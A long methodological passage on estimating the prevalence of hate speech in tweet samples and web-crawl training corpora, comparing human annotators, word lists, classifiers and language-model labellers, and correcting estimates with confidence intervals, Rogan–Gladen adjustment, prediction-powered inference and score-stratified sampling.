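HateDay also shows how detectors perform when hate speech is as rare as it really is. Tonneau and colleagues scored them by average precision. They ranked the texts from the highest detector score to the lowest. For each hateful text, they calculated the share of hateful texts among those ranked at or above it, then averaged these shares. A detector that ranked every hateful text above every harmless one would score 100%.

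| Test material | Average precision |
|---|---:|
| HateCheck, sentences written to test detectors | 87.2% |
| Existing academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | 9.4% |

Part of this drop occurs because hate speech is rarer in HateDay. A detector that ranked texts at random would score roughly the hateful share of the test material, which is under 1% for HateDay and much higher for a dataset full of hate speech. The detectors do much better than chance on HateDay, but their low score there is the relevant one for anyone who has to find hate speech among ordinary tweets. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. In the earlier work on Nigerian tweets, the best average precision was also much lower on the random sample, at 34%, than on the enriched samples, at 83 to 90%.

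A later study of the same day's tweets, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, took a random 30,000 per language or country and used Twitter's own policy as the definition. On average across the eight languages, only 0.29% were hateful. In India the share was about 0.56% (167 of 30,000), compared with 1.7% in HateDay. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since HateDay counts attacks on political groups and Twitter's policy doesn't list them as protected.

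### How far chance can move a small count

Suppose an auditor labels 2,000 random pages and finds 10 hateful ones, a share of 0.5%. Another random sample of 2,000 pages might easily have contained 6 or 15. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the share in the whole dataset. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

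The textbook method takes the observed share p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of pages. It works poorly when there are few hateful pages. With three in 2,000, the lower limit falls below zero. With none, the interval shrinks to 0%, even though the corpus may still contain hate speech.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible prevalence for which the observed share would be within 1.96 standard errors, working out the standard error from that possible prevalence instead of from the observed share. With z = 1.96, its limits are

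[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For ten hateful pages in 2,000, the interval runs from 0.27% to 0.92%. It extends further above 0.5% than below because the prevalence can't be negative. If the auditor had found no hateful pages, the interval would run from 0% to 0.19%.

The HateDay samples are ten times as large. For a share of 0.7% in 20,000 tweets, the margin is about 0.12 percentage points either way. Kenya's 31 hateful tweets give a Wilson interval from 0.11% to 0.22%, so chance cannot explain the gap between Kenya and India.

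Estimating the prevalence of a rare label precisely takes a large sample. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points requires about 3,000 random pages, and a margin of 0.05 points requires about 76,000. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 2,000 pages give about the same precision for a corpus of 10 billion pages as for one of 10 million. These margins don't account for labeling errors.

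### Pages from the same website

The formulas above apply when the auditor draws each page independently from the whole corpus. It's often easier to pick some websites and label several pages from each, or to open a few of the files in which the corpus is stored. But pages from one website tend to be alike, so after nine hateful pages from an extremist forum, a tenth adds little information about the rest of the web.

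Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pages per website and r is the correlation between pages on the same website (0 if they are no more alike than other pages, 1 if all pages on a website have the same label). If the auditor labels ten pages from each of 200 websites and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 pages give about as precise an estimate as 540 independent ones. If 0.5% of the labeled pages are hateful, the interval widens from 0.27–0.92% to roughly 0.16–1.54%.

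If the auditor takes ten pages from every chosen website, a page on a small site is also more likely to be selected than a page on a large one. The auditor can correct for this by choosing websites with probability proportional to their number of pages, or by weighting the results afterwards.

A simple random sample of pages remains valid even when harmful content is clustered in the corpus. If all the hate speech were on a handful of websites, each page would still have the same chance of selection, and the ordinary confidence interval would hold. The 30,000 random Kenyan tweets in the later study came from 13,760 accounts, so many accounts appeared more than once, but the 59 hateful tweets came from 57 accounts. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, by contrast, one account wrote 1,915 racist tweets, which are good evidence of that person's behavior but very weak evidence of how common racism is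 on Twitter.

### What the sample can stand for

A sample can only represent the collection it came from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. For HateDay, the frame was public, original tweets from one day, collected about ten minutes after posting, so it left out anything Twitter had removed by then. The country samples had a narrower frame because the researchers inferred location from what users had written in their profiles, which worked for only about a quarter of them.

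The two studies of Nigerian tweets show how much the sampling frame might matter. The random sample in NaijaHate was 0.16% hateful, compared with 0.3% for Nigeria in HateDay, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The guidelines were similar, but the first sample covered tweets from 2007 to 2023 and the second covered a single Wednesday. That day's news may have contributed to the gap. The confidence interval for a one-day sample can't show whether it did, because it doesn't include variation between days. The later study of the same day acknowledges this limitation in its own intervals.

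Auditors of a training corpus have an advantage here because they may hold the complete collection and can sample from all of it. If they sample only part of it, their figure may be wrong for the whole. Suppose the invented corpus has 8 million pages in English, 0.4% of them hateful, and 2 million in other languages, 0.9% of them hateful. An audit with only English-speaking annotators would report 0.4%, which is correct for English but too low for the corpus. An audit that labelled equal numbers of pages from both parts and took the plain average would report 0.65%. Weighting each part by its size gives the correct figure, 0.5%. The average of 0.29% in the later Twitter study also counts all eight languages equally, and weighting them by their number of tweets lowers it to 0.23%.

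The share of harmful content in one Common Crawl snapshot applies only to the pages that the crawler reached that month. These exclude pages behind a login and sites that block the crawler, so the share does not measure the web as a whole. It also may not hold for a corpus filtered from that snapshot.

### When an enriched sample is the better choice

Developers often need a dataset with a much higher share of hate speech than the corpus, because training a detector takes many hateful examples. In the invented corpus, 2,000 pages from the keyword search would include about 300 hateful ones, while finding 300 by random sampling would mean labelling about 60,000 pages. Enrichment also makes it possible to study rare kinds of hate. If only 500 pages in the corpus attacked a particular small group, a random sample of 2,000 would probably contain none of them.

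The enriched sample still needs variety. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), searching for slurs and profanity can help train a detector if the dataset also has enough abuse expressed without them. For datasets that rely too heavily on certain words, Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random posts that contain the same words. Most of the added posts will be harmless.

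A project that needs both a detector and a prevalence estimate can collect separate samples. In the Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues trained their detectors on the keyword sample and the detector-guided one, and kept the 30,000 random tweets for testing. Koch and colleagues drew 1,500 comments per country by keyword, 1,500 at random and 200 from comments without any keyword. They tested detectors on all three groups but used only the random group to estimate how common gender-related comments were.

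## Labelling the texts with people, word lists, classifiers and language models

Once an auditor has drawn a sample, each text needs a label from people, a word list, a classifier or a language model. These four methods differ in cost and in their typical errors.

### Human annotators

At one minute a page, labelling the invented corpus of 10 million pages would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Researchers on most projects also want several opinions on each text. People therefore tend to label hundreds or thousands of texts, and a detector labels the rest. For the audit by Mendu and colleagues, two experts with over five years' experience of such material labelled 491 pages, and GPT-4o labelled three million.

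Annotators get tired, miss allusions and misread slang. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree. The two experts' agreement was 0.77 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), and they discussed the pages they disagreed on to clarify the guidelines.

Annotators with expertise and a shared background can still disagree. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American Language who had studied linguistics judge texts in it. African American Language, also called African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. The three agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.62), much less on whether a language model should produce such a text (0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype (−0.02).

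### What a majority vote hides

Projects usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well against accidental errors. Suppose three annotators each wrongly mark 1% of harmless pages as hateful, independently of one another. Two or more of them will make the same mistake on only about 0.03% of harmless pages, which is a big improvement when the true prevalence is 0.5%.

A majority vote does much worse when people really hold different opinions. Suppose a quarter of readers find a certain kind of page hateful. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will label such a page hateful only 16% of the time, and a majority of five only 10%. Adding annotators makes the result more stable, but also makes the minority's view more likely to disappear from the labels.

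That minority may share a trait, such as age. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, give the example of the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators under 30 rated it 5 for offensiveness, while most of those aged 50 or over rated it 1. The majority label would therefore depend on the annotators' ages.

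Labels can also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in insults against Black people and more in African American English. An auditor who keeps every annotator's label can look for such patterns later, whereas the majority label alone doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

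### Word lists

Of the four methods, a word list needs the fewest resources. A program searches each text for the listed terms, which takes little computing power even for a large corpus, and anyone can read the list and repeat the search. Researchers still use word lists. *Safety Pretraining*, for example, counts harmful phrases this way and reports the counts alongside classifier scores.

Word lists typically make errors because they ignore context. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) used several lists to search sentences that mention named people, from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. One list was a refined selection from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech terms. Its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Another list, which C4's creators used as a filter, most often matched "dick", which is also a man's name. Lists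 also miss hate speech in ordinary words, as the Nigerian tweets showed.

Requiring several matches per page is one way to reduce false alarms. In their 2021 audit, Luccioni and Viviano tried this with one list of hate terms and another of sexual terms.

| Matches required | Pages flagged, hate terms | Pages flagged, sexual terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 or more | 17.78% | 2.36% |
| 3 or more | 6.38% | 1.36% |
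| 10 or more | 1.16% | 0.73% |

Requiring ten matches instead of one divides the share of pages flagged for hate terms by 15, but the share flagged for sexual terms by only three. This is probably because pornographic pages repeat their vocabulary, while many hate terms appear once or twice on pages about something else. Luccioni and Viviano required three matches for hate speech because word lists produce many false positives. The rule is sensible, but an equally cautious researcher could have required five and reported a much lower figure.

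### Classifiers and their thresholds

A classifier learns from a labelled dataset which features of a text tend to go with the label. Older classifiers count words and short phrases, while newer ones use neural networks that take account of the surrounding sentence. Creating the labelled dataset is the main expense, and a small classifier can then process millions of pages fairly cheaply.

Most classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as hateful. Here is how one imaginary classifier might perform on the invented corpus, in which 0.5% of pages are hateful:

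| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Labelled proportion | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 90% | 4% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0.02% | 0.17% | 88% |

With the same corpus and classifier, changing the threshold lowers the labelled proportion from 4.4% to 0.17%. At a threshold of 0.8, the proportion happens to be right because the classifier misses 20,000 hateful pages and flags 19,900 harmless ones, and these errors almost exactly cancel. Nobody could tell from the scores alone that 0.8 was the right choice.

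Real thresholds vary about as much. For Perspective API, Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8, in line with earlier research, while Mendu and colleagues used 0.4 because it worked best on their development data. For HateBERT, a classifier trained to detect hate speech, Mendu and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.05, and it found only 29% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic. Many of those pages contained harms other than hate, which HateBERT had not been trained to detect. After further training on web pages, its recall rose to 78%.

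Many classifiers handle long pages poorly because they are trained on short posts and can't process a whole page at once. Mendu and colleagues split pages into pieces of 500 characters, scored each piece with Perspective and kept the highest score. This prevents harmless text elsewhere on the page from lowering the score of a page with a hateful paragraph, but each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm. On their test pages, Perspective had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%.

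Classifiers make mistakes on words that appear mostly in hateful texts in their training data. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2021 test on HateCheck in which four detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18 to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. A likely reason is that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

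### Three detectors on 5.8 million pages

Luccioni and Viviano ran a word list and two classifiers on the same pages. They randomly chose 1% of the files in the Common Crawl snapshot from November and December 2020 and filtered the pages by language, which left 5,835,339 pages. They also read a sample of the pages that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Pages flagged | What the flagged pages included |
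|---|---:|---|
| Delimit, a neural network trained on social media posts | 5.24% | Pornography that mentions violence against ethnic groups |
| HateSonar, a simpler classifier trained on tweets and web forums | 4.02% | Debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories |
| Hatebase terms, with at least three matches | 6.38% | Racial slurs |

The detectors found different examples of clear hate speech, although the three shares look similar and Luccioni and Viviano described them that way. The word list agreed more with HateSonar than with Delimit, presumably because both rely on counting words. The share of the sample flagged by at least one detector is 15.6% if the three sets of pages didn't overlap, and 6.4% if the largest set contained the other two.

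Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, especially as the word list's total would have been 17.78% or 1.16% under other rules. The audit had no reference labels for web pages, so nobody knows how many of the flagged pages were harmless. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of harmless pages will flag about 4% of a corpus with no hate speech.

Luccioni and Viviano called their work a preliminary analysis and concluded that no general-purpose method of filtering a dataset was in sight. Their audit is better evidence that Common Crawl contained clear hate speech than of how much it contained.

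### Language models with written instructions

A language model can label a page from a prompt containing a definition and perhaps a few examples. The auditor doesn't need a large training set and can change the definition by editing the prompt. Running a large model costs far more per page than running a word list or a small classifier, but much less than paying people to read the page.

GPT-4o, with the prompt that Mendu and colleagues developed, had a precision of 73% and a recall of 61% for toxic hate and violence. For all five harms together, precision was 87% and recall 79%. The researchers then gave the same prompt to other models:

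| Model | Precision, any harm | Recall, any harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 76% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 71% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 50% | 3% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of pages flagged for each truly toxic page. This is 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for the DeepSeek model, so with the same instructions GPT-4o would flag roughly 15 times as many of these pages. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, which makes the comparison unfair to the other models, and all four models are now old. But an auditor who uses a published prompt can easily run it on a model it wasn't tuned for.

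To save money, Mendu and colleagues also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. For hate and violence, it had a precision of 59% and a recall of 44%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. HarmFormer also had the same trouble as GPT-4o with news reports of hate. A classifier trained on a language model's labels can learn that model's mistakes, and testing it on more labels from the same model won't reveal them.

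### Why the share fell from about 5% to 0.2%

Differences in definition, detector and snapshot could all have contributed to the much lower figure that Mendu and colleagues reported in 2025.

The definitions clearly affect the figures. Adding the pages that merely discuss hate or violence would raise the 2025 figure from 0.2% to 1.4%, still only about a third of HateSonar's figure. Some of the pornography that Delimit flagged would also have counted as sexual content in 2025. But the 2025 category includes the promotion of violence as well as hate, which should have made its share larger.

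The toxic pages GPT-4o missed can't explain much of the gap between its figure and 4%. If it caught 61% of toxic pages, and every page it flagged was truly toxic, the real share would be about 0.33%. The 61% is uncertain because the test set had only 43 pages with toxic hate or violence, but even at 46%, near the bottom of the confidence interval, the share would be only 0.43%. For the real share to be 4%, GPT-4o would have to do far worse on ordinary web pages than on the test pages.

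False positives in the older detectors are a more plausible explanation. The choice of detector can change the result greatly even when the text stays the same. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the C4 word list removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, and Perspective removed 0.11%, a 21-fold difference. Part of that difference again comes from differing definitions, because the word list is largely about sex.

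The two teams also used different snapshots of Common Crawl. Luccioni and Viviano used pages from late 2020, while Mendu and colleagues describe theirs only as a random sample. The mix of websites may have changed between snapshots, but neither team ran its detectors on the other's pages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Separating the definition from the detector is even harder. Delimit has no written definition of a hateful web page, only what it learned from the labels on social media posts. If it flags a violent pornographic page, the flag may be correct under a broad definition or a mistake under a narrow one. To separate the causes, researchers would need to have people label a random sample from one snapshot under both definitions, and then run all the detectors on that sample.

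### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Auditors often want to compare groups of texts, for example to see whether hate speech is more common on pages that mention a minority. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often a language model's labels lead to the wrong answer in such comparisons.

One study collected 37 labelling tasks from published research in social science, three of them about hate speech. Eighteen language models labelled the texts under several versions of the instructions, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then split the texts into pairs of groups, such as posts with and without the word "Trump", and tested whether a label was significantly more common in one group. They made 2,361 comparisons with human labels and repeated them with the models' labels.

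The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest models about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o's labels, the researchers found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show, and got the direction wrong in another 4%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of the difference was within 10% of the correct size only 2.7% of the time.

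The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from choices such as the model or the wording of the prompt, whether or not anyone intends them. Such conclusions are also easy to produce on purpose. A researcher who picked the model and prompt to suit a desired result could have found a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where none existed, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences.

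In one task, model labels that scored 96% for agreement with human labels still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. This can happen when a model makes few mistakes overall but makes most of them in one of the two groups being compared. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels cut false discoveries to about 10%, but such a small sample also misses many real differences.

The risk may be lower today, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and more capable models did better in the study. Borderline comparisons might also have come out differently with another sample of human labels, and that variation doesn't come from the models. But Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the labelling was easier than it would be in most audits. An auditor can at least choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and report the results from a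 few other models and prompts.

### Whose opinion a model's labels match

If a share is meant to describe what a group of people finds offensive, the model's labels also have to match that group's opinions. Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts that people of different ages, genders and levels of education had rated for politeness or offensiveness. They used the models' ratings to estimate each group's average rating, with a confidence interval, and checked how often the interval contained the average of the human ratings.

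GPT-5.2 did reasonably well on politeness, where its intervals contained the average for an age group 88 to 93% of the time. For offensiveness, its intervals did so only 11.7% of the time with plain instructions and 53.3% with a few rated examples. The largest errors were for people aged 50 and over. When the researchers corrected the model's estimates with up to 200 human ratings, the intervals contained the average 95% of the time.

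Asking the model to answer as a person of a particular age or background worked poorly. For offensiveness, the intervals contained the right average only 13.3% of the time, and never for people aged 35 to 49. More labels from the same model would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong number.

The study covered only two kinds of rating from one dataset, and judging offensiveness is more subjective than applying a detailed rule about hate speech. Its results are still a good reason not to describe a model's labels as the view of people in general without collecting ratings from some people.

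### Errors that depend on dialect

The best-known example of unequal errors concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large Twitter datasets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and found that annotators had more often labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and measured how often it wrongly assigned each label.

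| Dataset and label | False positive rate, African American English | False positive rate, white-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| First dataset, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset, "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Second dataset, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The gaps are very large for the broad labels. For hate speech they are much smaller, and in the first dataset they are reversed. This problem would therefore affect an audit that counts all offensive language much more than one that counts only hate speech. The real gaps for the broad labels may be even wider, because Sap and colleagues measured errors against the annotators' decisions. If annotators had wrongly called a tweet offensive, a classifier that repeated the mistake was counted as correct.

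Sap and colleagues also tested whether the annotators' lack of context was the cause. They collected five answers for each of 1,351 tweets. When people had no information about dialect, they judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of answers. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers mentioned the dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they asked people to consider the author's likely race. Some people may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But the tweets hadn't changed, so a good part of the original offensiveness must have come from how people read them.

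The problem extends beyond these two datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets, and all of the classifiers tended to flag African American English more often. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) reduced the problem by training a classifier to ignore signs of the dialect, which substantially lowered its false positive rate with little loss of accuracy.

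Later tests suggest that the effect persists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated pretraining-data filters on web texts in both dialects, and 13 of them, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove texts in African American Language. This evidence is indirect because the researchers compared the filters' scores without checking which texts were harmful, and they used software to identify the dialect. In a separate check on C4, annotators found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the software labeled with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of musicians.

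Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Rejected Dialects*, which studied reward models, the models that score possible answers while developers train a chatbot. The models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for African American Language than for mainstream white English. This gap is much smaller than those from 2019, but it concerns a different task. There is still little direct evidence about how the newest language models label hate speech in different dialects.

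The gaps between languages are clearer. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a word list to recent moderation models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues warn against looking only at false positives, because a detector that barely works in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which can look like fair treatment even though the detector is missing hate speech.

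### A difference between groups that does not exist

If a detector's error rates differ between groups, two equally hateful sets of pages can look very different. Suppose an auditor compares 100,000 pages by members of group A with 100,000 by members of group B. In both sets, 0.5% of the pages are hateful, and the detector finds 80% of those. But it also wrongly flags 2% of group A's non-hateful pages and 4% of group B's, perhaps because it often mistakes group B's dialect for abuse.

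| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful pages | 500 | 500 |
| Hateful pages flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 1,990 | 3,980 |
| All pages flagged | 2,390 | 4,380 |
| Labelled proportion | 2.4% | 4.4% |

The auditor would report that hate speech is nearly twice as common on group B's pages as on group A's. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain. Group A would reach the same labelled proportion of 4.4% only if about 3% of its pages were hateful, six times the share for group B.

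When hate speech is this rare, differences in recall have much less effect than differences in the false positive rate. If the detector found only 40% of group B's hateful pages, the labelled proportion would fall by 0.2 percentage points, from 4.4% to 4.2%. Doubling the false positive rate from 2% to 4% adds two percentage points, because that rate applies to the 99.5% of pages that are harmless.

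The false positive rate is the easier of the two error rates to check, because nearly every page in a random sample is harmless. With about 1,000 harmless pages from each group, labelled by people who know the dialect, an auditor could usually tell a rate of 2% from one of 4%.

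## Correcting the count for labelling errors

An auditor who knows a detector's error rates can use simple arithmetic to calculate the share of pages that are hateful from the share the detector flags. Hate speech is so rare, however, that a small mistake in those error rates can halve the result.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the hateful pages in the invented corpus and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 40,000 of the 50,000 hateful pages and 199,000 of the 9,950,000 harmless pages, or 239,000 in all. The detector therefore labels 2.39% of the corpus as hateful, almost five times the true share of 0.5%, and only 17% of the pages it flags are hateful.

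One tempting correction uses precision and recall, which developers often publish. Multiplying the labelled proportion by precision leaves only the correct flags, and dividing by recall makes up for the hateful pages that the detector missed:

prevalence = labelled proportion × precision / recall.

With the detector's precision on this corpus, the corrected prevalence is 2.39% × 0.167 / 0.8, or 0.5%. But an auditor rarely knows that precision. On a test set that is half hateful, the same detector's precision would be 98%. Using that figure gives a prevalence of 2.9%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 2.39%.

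### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Recall and the false positive rate are safer to carry from one dataset to another, because changing the proportion of hateful pages doesn't in itself change either of them. The flagged pages are the hateful ones that the detector caught plus the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so

labelled proportion = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

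Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (labelled proportion − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. For the invented corpus, it gives (2.39% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 0.5%.

The correction works perfectly here because the error rates are known exactly. A real auditor has to estimate them, and the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate:

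| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---:|---:|
| 1.8% | 0.75% |
| 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 2.2% | 0.24% |
| 2.4% | −0.01% |

After the auditor subtracts 2 points for false alarms, only 0.39 points remain, so overestimating false alarms by 0.2 points removes about half of the remainder. If the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the corrected prevalence would be below zero, which is impossible. Errors in recall matter much less. If the auditor assumed a recall of 70% instead of 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.57%.

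An error in the assumed false positive rate affects the formula's result less when the label is common. Suppose 20% of the pages in a corpus are offensive, and a detector for offensive pages has the same two error rates. It would flag 17.6% of the corpus. An auditor who assumed a false positive rate of 2.2% would get a corrected figure of 19.8%, which is close enough for most purposes.

Estimating a 2% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 19,000 pages that people have verified as harmless. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.75%. Annotators would have to label about 19,100 random pages from the corpus to find that many harmless ones, and about 95 of the pages they labelled would be hateful. Counting those 95 gives a prevalence of 0.5% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which is more precise than the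 corrected estimate.

Measuring the error rates on a corpus just to correct a single share therefore makes little sense. The correction is more useful when someone has already measured the rates, but then the auditor has to assume that they also apply to the new corpus. HateDay showed that detectors that do well on academic datasets can do badly on random tweets, so test-set results provide little support for that assumption.

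Leaving the share uncorrected is also risky. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, found that raw counts can work if the classifier flags the right number of texts in its training data and the new dataset has the same or nearly the same prevalence as that data. The second condition is hard to check, because the prevalence is what the auditor is trying to measure. A classifier with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.2% would flag 0.5% of the invented corpus, which is the correct share. But if 1% of the pages were hateful, it would flag only 0.8%, and if 0.1% were, it would flag 0.26%.

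Some corrections do better by using a classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no flags. Tasche (2019) compared several methods in simulations for *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* and found that the plain Rogan–Gladen-type correction produced the longest confidence intervals. More accurate classifiers shortened the intervals. The simulated prevalences were 5% and 20%, so hate speech at 0.5% is a harder case than either.

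### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating recall and the false positive rate. People label a random sample, and the detector labels both the sample and the rest of the corpus. The sample shows how far the detector's share is from the human one, and the auditor subtracts that difference from the detector's share for the corpus:

estimate = flagged share of corpus − (flagged share of sample − hateful share of sample).

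Suppose annotators find 10 hateful pages in a sample of 2,000, and the detector flags 48 pages in the same sample. The detector overstates the hateful share of the sample by 1.9 percentage points (2.4% − 0.5%). Subtracting this from 2.39% gives a corrected estimate of 0.49%.

On average over many samples, the method gives the right answer however bad the detector is, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, the detector could easily have flagged 55 pages in the sample by chance instead of 48. The estimate would then fall to 0.14%, even though the annotators had found the same 10 hateful pages.

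The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Applying the variance formulas given by Chen and colleagues to the invented corpus, with 2,000 random pages labelled by people, gives these figures:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates measured on the same 2,000 pages | 0.41 |
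| Prediction-powered inference, plain version | 0.32 |
| Human labels alone | 0.16 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | 0.15 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the plain version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But in this example, both are worse than ignoring the detector and counting the 10 hateful pages. The detector raises so many false alarms that random variation in their number outweighs the information it provides.

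The tuned version repairs this by giving the detector less influence:

estimate = hateful share of sample + w × (flagged share of corpus − flagged share of sample).

A weight w of 1 gives the plain version, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. When the corpus is much larger than the sample, the best weight is the hateful share of flagged pages minus the hateful share of unflagged pages, about 0.17 here. An extra flag then counts as about a sixth of a hateful page, instead of a whole one as in the plain version. In the sample with 55 flags, the tuned estimate is 0.5% + 0.17 × (2.39% − 2.75%), or 0.44%.

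Adding the detector's flags to the human labels gives only a small gain. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive, for comparisons of translation systems, that the proportion of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the automatic and human scores, provided there is far more unlabelled than labelled text. The same algebra applies here. The correlation between the detector's flags and the true labels is 0.36, so the detector would save about 13% of the labels. An auditor with the detector and 2,000 labels could therefore do about as well as one with 2,300 labels and no detector. A correlation of 0.8 would save 64% of the labels.

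In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the best weight from the sample, and ten hateful pages are not much to go on.

Keeping a model's probabilities can help, because a page with a 45% probability of being hateful differs from one with a 1% probability, even if both are labelled "not hateful". In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested this with three language models on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and two datasets about other subjects. They compared how common hate speech was on different platforms, using 300 human labels to correct the models' output for 2,974 comments.

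With the plain correction, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels reduced the typical error by 3.5% to 15%, but two of the three models still did worse than human labels alone. When Wang and Li instead used the human labels to learn how to interpret each model's output, all three models did better than human labels alone, and probabilities again did slightly better than yes-or-no labels.

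### Sampling guided by the detector's scores

A detector can be much more useful for deciding which pages people should label. Suppose annotators label 1,000 random flagged pages and 1,000 random unflagged ones. On average they will find 167 hateful pages among the flagged ones and one among the unflagged ones. The auditor then weights each part by its share of the corpus:

2.39% × 16.7% + 97.61% × 0.1% = 0.4% + 0.1% = 0.5%.

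The detector's errors don't bias this estimate, because people labelled a random sample from each part. The standard error is 0.10 points, compared with 0.16 for 2,000 pages chosen at random from the whole corpus. A random sample of the whole corpus would need about 4,700 labelled pages to reach 0.10.

More than 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged pages. The annotators found one hateful page among 1,000, but by chance they could easily have found none or three, which would have made the estimate 0.4% or 0.7%. With such small counts, an interval of two standard errors either way is also unreliable.

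Labelling more of the unflagged pages helps a little. The standard error is lowest with about 440 flagged pages and 1,560 unflagged ones, but it only falls to 0.09 points. This split, called Neyman allocation, sets the number of labels for each group according to the group's size and how much the true labels within it vary.

An auditor can use the detector's scores to divide the corpus more finely. Suppose 500,000 of the unflagged pages scored just below the threshold and contain 7,500 of the 10,000 missed hateful pages. If the auditor treated these pages as a third part and again divided the 2,000 labels to minimize the standard error, that error would be about 0.07 percentage points. Only about half of the labels would then go to the 9.3 million pages with the lowest scores, although they make up 93% of the corpus.

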